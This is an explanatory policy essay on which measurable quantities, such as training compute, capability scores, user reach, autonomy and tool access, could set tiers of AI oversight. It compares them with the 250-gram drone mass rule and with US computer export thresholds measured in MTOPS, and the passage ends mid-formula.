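# Which measurable quantities could set the level of AI oversight, as mass does for drones

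## What makes a quantity fit to sort things by hazard

Governments usually sort the firms or products in an industry into tiers of oversight, each with its own duties, and they often sort by a number. For drones, the number is mass. Drones under 250 grams are exempt from many of the duties that apply to heavier ones. Anyone can check a drone's mass with a kitchen scale, and mass affects how much harm a drone does when it falls. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no equally obvious quantity, so lawmakers who want to sort AI systems by number must first decide what to measure.

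Five quantities are the main candidates: the amount of computation used to build a system, its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, the number of people who use it, how far it acts without a person's approval, and what it can access, such as the internet or a bank account. All five are proxies, which regulators measure because they cannot measure the hazard itself, or cannot measure it in time. A threshold is the value of a proxy at which a higher tier begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that any threshold is a compromise, since most risks rise gradually and a threshold divides them at a single point.

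### The parts of an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and developers usually create it by training it to learn from data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers inside it that shape its responses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

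Inference is using a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also takes computation, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains on hard reasoning tasks when models use more of it for intermediate steps before answering. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little to no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents.

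An AI system consists of a model and the software around it, such as a chat window, content filters or tools. Training compute is a property of the model, but users, permissions and connections must be measured separately for each system built from it, and one model can be part of thousands of systems.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A drone's mass indicates how hard it can hit, but not how many people are below it or how often its motor fails. Safety engineers keep these matters separate, but *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

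A hazard is the harm a thing could do if it failed or if someone misused it. Exposure is how many people or systems that harm could reach. Risk adds probability. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) carries that definition over to AI. A simple product puts the pieces together:

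risk = (harm if it fails) × (people reached) × (chance of failure)

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses a similar formula, with vulnerability as the third factor, and illustrates it with a chemical plant. The owner can switch to less dangerous chemicals, build far from any town, or give the workers protective clothing, and each step lowers a different factor. The paper uses the multiplication sign loosely, to show that the factors interact. Nobody has the figures to calculate the product for a real AI system.

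The choice of factor matters because it can put two systems with the same expected loss in different tiers. Suppose a tax chatbot serves 100 million people, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each of them over a year, and costs a user $10 when it fails. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that an agent runs the payroll of 1,000 firms, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing each, and costs a firm $100,000 when it fails. The expected loss is again $1 million. A threshold on the number of users would put only the chatbot in the higher tier, and a threshold on the loss per failure would put only the agent there.

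The five candidates for AI divide among the same factors. Training compute and capability scores relate to the worst harm a model could do. Tool access relates to the harm a particular system could do, since an agent without access to payments cannot empty an account. Reach, the number of people or businesses that use a system, measures exposure. Autonomy mostly affects the third factor, because a person who approves each step has a chance to stop a mistake before it does damage.

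Some proposals combine several factors in one figure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes "Effective Compute-at-Risk", which multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors, autonomy and reach. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, with autonomy set relative to the most agentic system in the sector and reach relative to the most widely deployed. Reach has a small minimum for any model above a capability threshold, so that a very capable model locked in a test environment doesn't count as free of risk. A combined figure is closer to what regulators care about, but autonomy and reach have to be estimated, and estimates are much easier to dispute than a drone's weight.

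### Six tests for a proxy

Whether a quantity can do for AI what mass does for drones depends on how it fares on six questions.

1. Does it track the hazard? Things with a higher value should, as a rule, be able to do more harm.
2. Is it known before the harm? A number that arrives only after release cannot trigger precautions during training.
3. Can an outsider verify it? Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning: where firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.
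4. Is it cheap and simple to measure? If experts disagree about the method, they will also disagree about who is over the line.
5. Does it stay valid over time?
6. Is it hard to game? Gaming means changing the measured value without changing the hazard.

Lawmakers use similar tests. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the state's frontier AI law SB 53, requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Under subdivision (b), the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues identified almost the same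 three considerations in June 2025.

The list doesn't cover gaming or how closely the number tracks the hazard. It deals with the passage of time through the annual review, but that review has limited force because a new threshold needs a new statute. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the department.

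Heim and Koessler (2024) work through these tests most systematically in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They name six features of a useful metric, five of which match questions in the list above. The sixth is that the metric should rise with the cost of development, so that the duties fall on firms able to afford them. This is a reasonable aim for a regulator, but it concerns the burden of the rules more than the hazard. They also give eleven metrics a preliminary rating, which includes how often regulators would have to update each one. Five of the eleven show the pattern.

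| Heim and Koessler's ratings | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known in advance | Verifiable by outsiders | Need for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before deployment, not before development | Medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before deployment, not before development | Medium | High |
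| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium | Low |

The quantities closest to risk are the hardest to measure, and harm is known only after it happens. Training compute does well on nearly every test except the first. Heim and Koessler attribute this weakness to the loose correlations between compute and a model's error on its training task, between that error and the model's capabilities, and between those capabilities and risk. Their ratings are rough, as they acknowledge, and they criticize capability evaluations more in their discussion than the "medium" ratings suggest. The eleven metrics do not include autonomy or tool access, which drew less attention in 2024 than they do now that agents are widely used.

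Researchers disagree about how to weigh these tests against each other. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds that some favour compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them as poor proxies, and others accept them only in combination with a measure closer to the risk.

### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold based on an imperfect proxy misses some dangerous systems and catches some harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better proxy. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the most advanced models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold at 10²⁴ would have left a wide margin of safety but burdened many developers whose models later proved harmless. A threshold at 10²⁶ would have covered almost no existing models and relied on those models being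 safe.

Training compute and capability scores can both miss dangerous specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for particular biological tasks, such as predicting protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, so a compute threshold set for general-purpose models misses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general tests.

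How serious each error is depends on the duties in the higher tier. If a developer above the line only has to notify a regulator, catching a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork. If the developer has to delay a release or install expensive security, the same mistake is serious. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude proxies should trigger light, reversible duties, and that more burdensome ones should wait for a closer look at the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute is too indirect a measure of risk for a low figure to justify going ahead with something dangerous.

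### Two kinds of drift

A threshold that sorts systems well one year may sort them badly a few years later, even if nobody games it. This drift takes two forms.

The same amount of compute yields more capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get a given ability out of less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate the rate directly from data on individual models and got anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, by a method it calls "quite unreliable". At a factor of 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. At a factor of 60, that drop would take less than seven months. A regulator who wanted a compute threshold to keep matching the same level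 of capability would have to keep lowering it, without knowing how fast.

In the other form, more and more systems exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's supply of AI computation, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and two exceeded 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above the lower figure and between 45 and 148 above the higher one (90% intervals). Their database covers only notable models, which pushes the estimates down. A tier meant for a handful of exceptional models would then include many more, and the regulator would need more staff to oversee them.

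Rising capability per operation is a reason to lower the threshold, while crowding is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler attribute the two to different causes. Better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can do, while cheaper chips only let more firms afford it. They add that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because a society that has learned to defend itself may face less risk from the same model.

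Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This avoids crowding the higher tier, but the threshold rises as the largest run grows, so a model can drop out of the tier even though its dangerous abilities have not changed.

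### Four families of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI developers into four groups and advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to spare start-ups, a threshold on the developer's size, such as its headcount or revenue, does that directly. American workplace-safety rules, for example, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. But size is a poor guide to hazard. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models with a small organisation, while a size threshold would put an old industrial giant that is only trying out AI in the higher tier.

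The second family measures the resources used in development, either money or training compute. Bommasani and colleagues think compute is probably the best measure of these resources, but they would not use it alone. They think it may work best as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

Measured properties of the model track the hazard more closely. A regulator could test how well a model finds flaws in software, much as laboratories test children's products for lead, which American law limits to 100 parts per million. But experts have not yet agreed which AI tests deserve the same trust.

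The last family of quantities measures observed impact, such as the number of commercial users. The European Union already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in its territory. For AI, this number can be known only after deployment, and it may never be known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

Training compute, capability scores and reach all fit this scheme. Autonomy and tool access fit less well, because the four families describe developers and their models, while the business that deploys an agent often decides how much the agent may do unsupervised and which accounts it can access. That business may not have trained any model, and it can change both settings long after the developer has reported its numbers.

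## The 250-gram line for drones

In many countries, drone rules change at 250 grams. The number comes from a task force that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened in October 2015 to advise it on registering small drones. The group's 25 members included pilots' associations, Amazon, Walmart and DJI, the world's largest drone company. They had less than a month to finish.

The FAA wanted a register linking each drone to its owner, and asked a task force which drones posed so little danger that owners need not register them. According to the Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the members discussed speed, kinetic energy, payload, cameras, GPS and autonomous flight before they settled on mass. They expected owners to comply with a mass limit because it would be easy to understand.

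### How the task force calculated it

An object carrying 80 joules of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from eight metres, has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The task force took this figure from a 2012 report by MITRE, an American research organisation, and then calculated how heavy a falling drone would have to be to carry 80 joules.

A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. From then on it falls at a constant speed, its terminal velocity:

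mg = ½ρC<sub>d</sub>Av², so v² = 2mg / (ρC<sub>d</sub>A)

Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air, A is the area the drone presents to the air, and C<sub>d</sub> is its drag coefficient, which is low for streamlined shapes and high for blunt ones. Putting this speed into the formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², gives:

energy = m²g / (ρC<sub>d</sub>A)

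The task force assumed an air density of 1.225 kg/m³, an area of 0.02 m² (10 by 20 centimetres) and a drag coefficient of 0.3. Under these assumptions, a 250-gram drone lands at about 26 metres per second with about 83 joules of kinetic energy. A 245-gram drone would land with 80 joules, and the task force rounded that mass up to 250 grams. The energy is proportional to the square of the mass, so a drone twice as heavy but of the same size and shape lands with four times the energy.

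Only then did the task force estimate how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed one failure per 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them outdoors and unprotected:

deaths per flight hour = (0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is less than one death per 20 million flight hours. The task force judged this acceptable because it put the tolerable risk for airliners at around 10⁻⁹ and the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at around 5 × 10⁻⁵. The task force chose the energy first and checked the death rate afterwards, so the 250-gram line does not follow from a target death rate.

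Mass affects that rate far less than the number of failures and the number of people below do. If every impact were fatal, the 0.3 in the formula would become 1, and the estimate would still be only about one death per 6 million hours.

Some members thought the line was so low that registering toys would discredit the system, and others wanted no exemption at all. Groups representing pilots of ordinary aircraft pointed out that nobody had data on what a drone does to an engine or rotor, so the calculation left out collisions in the air. All members agreed that the FAA should not use the number for operating restrictions or categories in later rules unless safety concerns required it.

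### DJI's objection

A year later, two DJI employees, Stockwell and Schulman (2016), criticized the calculation in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*. They traced the 80-joule figure back through its sources. MITRE had copied a curve relating energy to the chance of death from a British defence ministry paper on accidental explosions. That paper had taken it from an American report on explosives safety, which had taken it from guidance for missile test ranges. The original data came from a 1968 study that estimated casualties in a nuclear war.

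The researchers in 1968 mostly used projectiles lighter than 10 grams, such as small steel balls, and extrapolated to objects as heavy as 50 kilograms. They also assumed that nuclear war had destroyed the hospitals, so they counted 10% of superficial wounds as fatal. Stockwell and Schulman compared the curve with police records of "less-lethal" munitions such as beanbag rounds. The curve predicts that 80% to 95% of hits with the munitions they list would kill, but in the records, 8 people died and 782 were injured.

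They also disputed the task force's assumptions about drones, and each correction raised the mass limit. They argued that the task force's drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a sports car, while a quadcopter with four propellers sticking out is closer to 1. A drone also tends to rotate when it hits someone, so it may transfer only a third of its energy.

| Assumptions | Mass limit |
|---|---|
| The task force's own | 250 g |
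| Drag coefficient of 1 | 450 g |
| Also an area of 0.03 m² | 550 g |
| Also only a third of the energy transferred | 1.1 kg |
| Also 200 joules allowed instead of 80, and a larger drone | 2.2 kg |

Stockwell and Schulman proposed the last figure, 2.2 kg. With a drag coefficient of 1, the formula gives that mass only for a drone with an area of about 0.065 m², more than three times what the task force assumed. Heavier drones are usually bigger, so that area is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on the size assumed for the drone.

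DJI stood to benefit from a 2.2 kg limit, which would have put its popular Phantom 3, at about 1.2 kg, in the lowest-risk group. *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today's Drone Regulations* (2017), an article republished by the US defence information centre DSIAC, called the paper thorough but self-serving. Stockwell and Schulman also quote the task force's warning against using 250 grams for other purposes but omit its final clause, which makes an exception for safety concerns.

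The 250-gram figure spread well beyond its original purpose. By the end of 2016, it had appeared in a draft European regulation and in news reports about new rules in Canada and Russia. Austria had a similar limit based on energy, 79 joules.

### What the impact tests found

FAA-funded research soon supported the objection to the old curve. In *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation*, Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues (2016) analysed tests in which a Phantom 3 struck a crash-test dummy's head. A revision in April 2017 added a comparison with steel and wooden blocks of the same mass, dropped at nearly the same speed. The blocks had a 99% chance of causing at least a moderate head injury, compared with less than 0.1% for the drone. The chance of a serious neck injury was about two in three for the blocks and less than one in eight for the drone. A plastic drone bends when it hits, and it rolls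 away if the impact is slightly off-centre.

According to the trade news site DroneLife (2017), DJI said the study validated the company's own findings. The study did show that the old curve was much too pessimistic for plastic quadcopters. It gave less support to a 2.2 kg limit, since the drone in these tests weighed little more than half that.

A larger follow-up, *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021), used human cadavers as well as dummies. In 33 high-speed drone impacts on four cadavers, there was one skull fracture, caused by a Phantom 3 travelling at about 22 metres per second. Most impacts were hard enough to suggest a concussion, which researchers cannot diagnose in a cadaver. DJI and other manufacturers gave the project substantial support.

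Other tests were less reassuring. *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes experiments with an instrumented dummy in which the risk of injury rose with the drone's mass. The estimated risk of serious injury exceeded 50% for several falling drones, and the study concludes that the larger models were not safe to fly over people in their current form.

Heavier drones therefore tend to be more dangerous, but a drone's construction can matter more than its mass. In the cadaver project, the SenseFly eBee+, a flexible fixed-wing drone of about 1.1 kg, had a low risk of fracturing a skull. The stiffer DJI Mavic Pro had a higher risk, although it weighs only about 0.75 kg. Fixed-wing drones with a propeller at the front had at least three times the injury potential of those with one at the back, because the motor and a pointed nose hit first. Small differences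 in how a drone hit also had large effects, which no single measurement of the drone could predict. Tilting a Phantom 3 by nine degrees and moving the point of impact by two inches cut the acceleration of the head by 73%.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

A line at 250 grams gives manufacturers a reason to build drones that weigh slightly less. The resulting unusual concentration of products just under a threshold is called bunching. DJI's Mini drones, several of which weigh 249 grams, are the best-known example. UK Drone Map (2026), an unofficial website for drone pilots, attributes the series' popularity to its weight being under 250 grams.

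Whether building a drone just under 250 grams counts as gaming the rule depends on what the manufacturer would have built otherwise. Cutting a drone from 251 to 249 grams reduces its falling energy by less than 2%, yet frees the owner from the duties that apply from 250 grams. Cutting a planned 400-gram drone to 249 grams, with the same size and shape, reduces the energy by about 60%. A safety regulator would want the second change, even if the manufacturer made it only to spare customers paperwork. Gaming in the strict sense leaves the hazard unchanged, but it is hard to remove much mass from a drone without making it less dangerous to people below.

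The maker can still offset part of the gain. Energy also depends on area, so a 249-gram drone with half the area the task force assumed would land with about 165 joules instead of 83. Better materials can have a similar effect over time, which is a form of drift. When the FAA wrote its rules for flights over people, it expected light drones to become stiffer and perform better, which would make their rotors more likely to cut someone.

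A mass limit can even discourage safety equipment. Propeller guards protect people's skin, but their weight could push a 249-gram drone over the limit. The FAA counts everything attached to the aircraft from takeoff to landing, so owners can't get around the limit by adding equipment after weighing the drone, and a pilot who adds guards has to weigh it again.

### What regulators added to mass

The American rules for flying over people use a mass limit for the lightest drones and other tests for the rest. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) sets out four categories.

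| Category | What the drone must satisfy | Who shows that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less | The pilot, with a scale |
| 2 | Causes less injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) | Whoever designs, makes or modifies it, by a method the FAA has accepted |
| 3 | Causes less injury than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | The same as for Category 2 |
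| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate that allows such flights | The FAA, through certification |

The first three categories also exclude drones with exposed rotors that would cut skin. Because Category 3 allows worse injuries, the FAA requires pilots to keep those drones away from open-air crowds. Pilots can fly them over a closed site where everyone has been warned, or pass over bystanders without lingering.

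The FAA's energy limits and the task force's 83 joules for a falling 250-gram drone measure different things, so the limits are less strict than they look. The 83 joules is all the energy the drone carries. The FAA's limits describe the injury a hard object would cause by delivering a certain amount of energy, so a soft drone can carry much more and still pass. Arterburn and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a Phantom 3 would need at least 128 foot-pounds to reach a force that steel and wood reached at about 23. Manufacturers can benefit from this softness under an injury test, but weighing a drone doesn't measure it.

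Boeing wanted the FAA to also add an energy limit of 10 foot-pounds to Category 1. The FAA refused because a pilot can weigh a drone without special equipment, while an energy limit would require an agreed method of proving compliance. DJI and others objected that 250 grams was too low and that the 2015 task force had never meant it as an operating limit. The FAA replied that it had also relied on a second advisory committee and its own analysis, and that heavier drones could still qualify through the other categories. A large group of hobbyists can therefore use a cheap test, while manufacturers who think their heavier drones are safe can use a more accurate and expensive one.

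European rules depend on both the drone's design and where it flies. The EU sorts drones into classes, and the Digital Camera World article *Drone weight rules are about to change* gives the limits as 250 grams for class C0 and 900 grams for C1. The UK has its own similar classes and will accept EU class marks until the end of 2027.

The British rules depend on both a drone's class and where it flies. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, drones under 250 grams and those in the lightest classes may fly over people not involved in the flight. A drone in the UK2 class must stay 30 metres from them, or 5 metres in low-speed mode. A drone under 2 kg without that class mark must stay 50 metres away. Heavier drones, up to 25 kg, must also stay 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. Distance reduces exposure, which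 was a fixed number in the American calculation.

On January 1, 2026, the UK also lowered the mass at which a pilot must pass an online theory test from 250 grams to 100, so 249-gram models lost one of their main advantages. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the change could affect up to 500,000 people, including those who fly some of the most popular drones.

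The old lethality calculation cannot explain the new line. On the task force's assumptions, a 100-gram drone would land with about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy the task force accepted. The test is free and is meant to teach the safety rules, so the regulator can justify requiring it even for drones that are unlikely to kill anyone.

The British rules also depend on whether the drone has a camera. The person responsible for a drone must register if it weighs at least 250 grams, or at least 100 grams with a camera. From 2028, older drones that weigh at least 100 grams and have a camera will need remote ID, which broadcasts identifying information during flight, according to *UK CAA Drone Rule Changes Explained* by the pilots' association FPV UK. A camera makes a drone easier to use for spying but doesn't change how hard it lands.

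### From weight to stall speed

For small aircraft that carry people, the FAA went further and dropped its weight limit. Light-sport aircraft are simple recreational machines with less strict certification requirements than ordinary aeroplanes. The FAA had capped their weight at 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), as Aerospace America reported. In July 2025 it published a rule that replaces the cap with performance limits. AIN's *FAA Announces Final Mosaic Rule Oshkosh Event* (2025) quotes the agency's explanation that the weight limit "hinders safety-enhancing designs". Under a fixed cap, a stronger frame leaves less weight for fuel and passengers. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* lists better ruggedness and fuel capacity among the rule's intended results.

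The main limit is now stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gives the maximum for certification as 61 knots for aeroplanes and 45 for gliders. The certification changes took effect on July 24, 2026. Holders of a sport pilot licence have a separate limit of 59 knots with the flaps retracted, according to the FAA's *MOSAIC Pilot Certification Briefing*.

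Stall speed has a close physical connection to harm. An aircraft that can fly slowly can also land slowly, and the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed. The formula even resembles the one for a falling drone:

v² = 2mg / (ρC<sub>L</sub>S)

Here S is the area of the wing and C<sub>L</sub> is the most lift its shape can produce. Mass is still in the formula, but a designer can now add weight to strengthen the cabin if the wing grows enough to keep the stall speed down. A stall-speed limit is harder to check than a mass limit, because someone has to fly the aircraft at its maximum takeoff weight and measure the speed. An aeroplane manufacturer can manage that, but it would be absurd to require a similar test from someone who has bought a toy drone.

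### Why mass works for drones

Even DJI's paper accepts sorting drones by mass and disputes only the 250-gram threshold. Stockwell and Schulman point out that mass is far easier to measure than a drone's other characteristics. Mass is also physically linked to injury, because a heavier drone hits harder when it falls. The tests showed that injury also depends on how the drone is built, but they did not disprove the link to mass.

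Mass is also largely fixed when the drone leaves the factory, so a buyer knows before the first flight which rules apply. A software update cannot make the drone heavier. Owners can change the mass by attaching things, but anyone with a cheap scale can detect the change without the maker's cooperation or any expertise in aerodynamics.

These advantages apply to only one kind of harm, a drone falling on someone. Regulators can't tell from a drone's mass whether it can film through a bedroom window, which is why the UK also asks about cameras. Nor can they tell whether a 100-gram payload is medicine or explosive, or whether the pilot means to deliver a parcel or fly into the path of an airliner.

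## Computer speed in export controls

A drone's mass remains a fair guide to its impact for years, but a computer that is exceptionally fast when officials write a rule can be ordinary two years later. The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when it used computing speed to decide which computers needed an export licence. It raised the limit repeatedly, replaced the measure in 2006, and now applies a similar measure to AI chips.

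Export controls on fast computers were meant to limit what foreign militaries could do with them. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, such machines let armed forces develop weapons with fewer expensive prototypes. They also have many civilian uses, and an inspector can't tell from the hardware which use a buyer has in mind. Speed gives some idea of which problems a machine can solve in a useful amount of time, but only a rough one, because the official rating measured raw performance and not how well a machine ran a particular program, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out.

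### What MTOPS counted

In 1991, the Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). "Theoretical" means that the manufacturer calculated the rating from the design instead of timing the machine on a real task. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the method, which has three steps:

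1. Work out how many million operations per second each processing element can perform at best.
2. Multiply by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it handles: 1/3 + (word length / 96).
3. Add the elements together, counting those after the first at a discount.

The adjustment is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. An element that performs 3,000 million operations per second therefore rates 3,000 MTOPS on 64-bit numbers and 2,000 on 32-bit numbers. When elements share memory, the fastest counts in full and the others at 75%, so four elements of 3,000 MTOPS each come to 3,000 + (3 × 0.75 × 3,000) = 9,750 MTOPS. The discount can be much steeper for elements that do not share memory, depending on how many there are and how fast their connections are.

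An exporter could work all this out before a sale, and officials could check it against the design. But the calculation was much harder than weighing a drone, and it became harder as chip designs diversified.

### From 1,500 to 190,000

From January 1996, the export rules sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially banned. Most of the argument was about the third group, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel.

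The limits for this group appear in three rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). They also appear in two audits, the one from 2000 and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

| Announced | Licence needed above | Government source |
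|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS | GAO, 2000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | GAO, 2000 |
| July 1999 and February 2000 | Two increases, reaching 20,000 for civilian buyers | Bureau of Export Administration, 1999; GAO, 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Bureau of Export Administration, 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Bureau of Export Administration, 2001 |
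| January 2002 | 190,000 | GAO, 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006 |

Between 1996 and 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. The legal process could not keep up. Exporters also had to notify the government before certain sales, and the speed threshold for this requirement could rise only after Congress had been given 180 days' notice. An increase announced in August 2000 was therefore not due to take effect until February 26, 2001, by which time the President had already announced the next one.

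Officials also forgot some of the thresholds. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the provision in 2006, admitting that it had repeatedly overlooked the figure and that national security controls no longer applied to any computer that slow.

### What the auditors found

A law passed in 1997 required the President to justify each increase in the speed limit to Congress. The justification had to cover whether other countries sold computers with speeds between the old and new limits, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate.

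The industry expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report mentioned 22 applications in all and did not assess how national security would be affected if China or Russia could run any of them.

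The increase to 190,000 had even less support. The President's report named ten companies and predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for such a server. The prediction came from industry. The review itself had been prompted by a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, and one of the coalition's two co-chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs.

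Commerce did not formally study foreign supply. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. The department's own data showed little sign of a lost market. In 2001, it received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. Earlier evidence had also cast doubt on the concern about foreign competition. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the third group of countries.

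The new limit was also far above the speeds at which computers became useful for weapons. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs. By then, the limit mostly reflected which computers were about to become common. Defense officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

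Commerce replied that the industry's letter was not the only reason for the review. It said most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, wanted to stop controlling computers. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but thought the conclusion was right, because countries could link slower machines to get the same computing power.

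### Clusters of ordinary machines

Two years earlier, GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason. A government advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of readily available computers with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set in August 2000. Each machine in a cluster could be well under the limit, so a buyer could assemble a large computer from many small purchases that needed no licence. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, which was in the third group of countries.

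Clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. The networking equipment was on sale around the world, some of the software was free, and universities taught the methods. Controls on individual machines could not prevent clustering. Officials also could not rate a cluster by multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because a cluster spends time dividing up tasks and exchanging intermediate results, so its real performance depends on the network and the problem.

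MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single computer's performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out factors such as how quickly data arrived from memory. A group of experts found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by up to a factor of two, and warned that the gap might grow.

Analysts and officials disagreed about how well clusters could replace a large computer. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. Some problems cannot be divided among machines at all, and running a cluster without a manufacturer's software took a lot of manual work. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, but some of the department's officials thought clusters made all controls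 on fast computers useless. The evidence suggests that licences could still make some military work slower and more laborious but could not cap the computing power a country acquired.

### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement measure, adjusted peak performance, narrowed the control to machines that clusters could not easily replace. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second:

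adjusted peak performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

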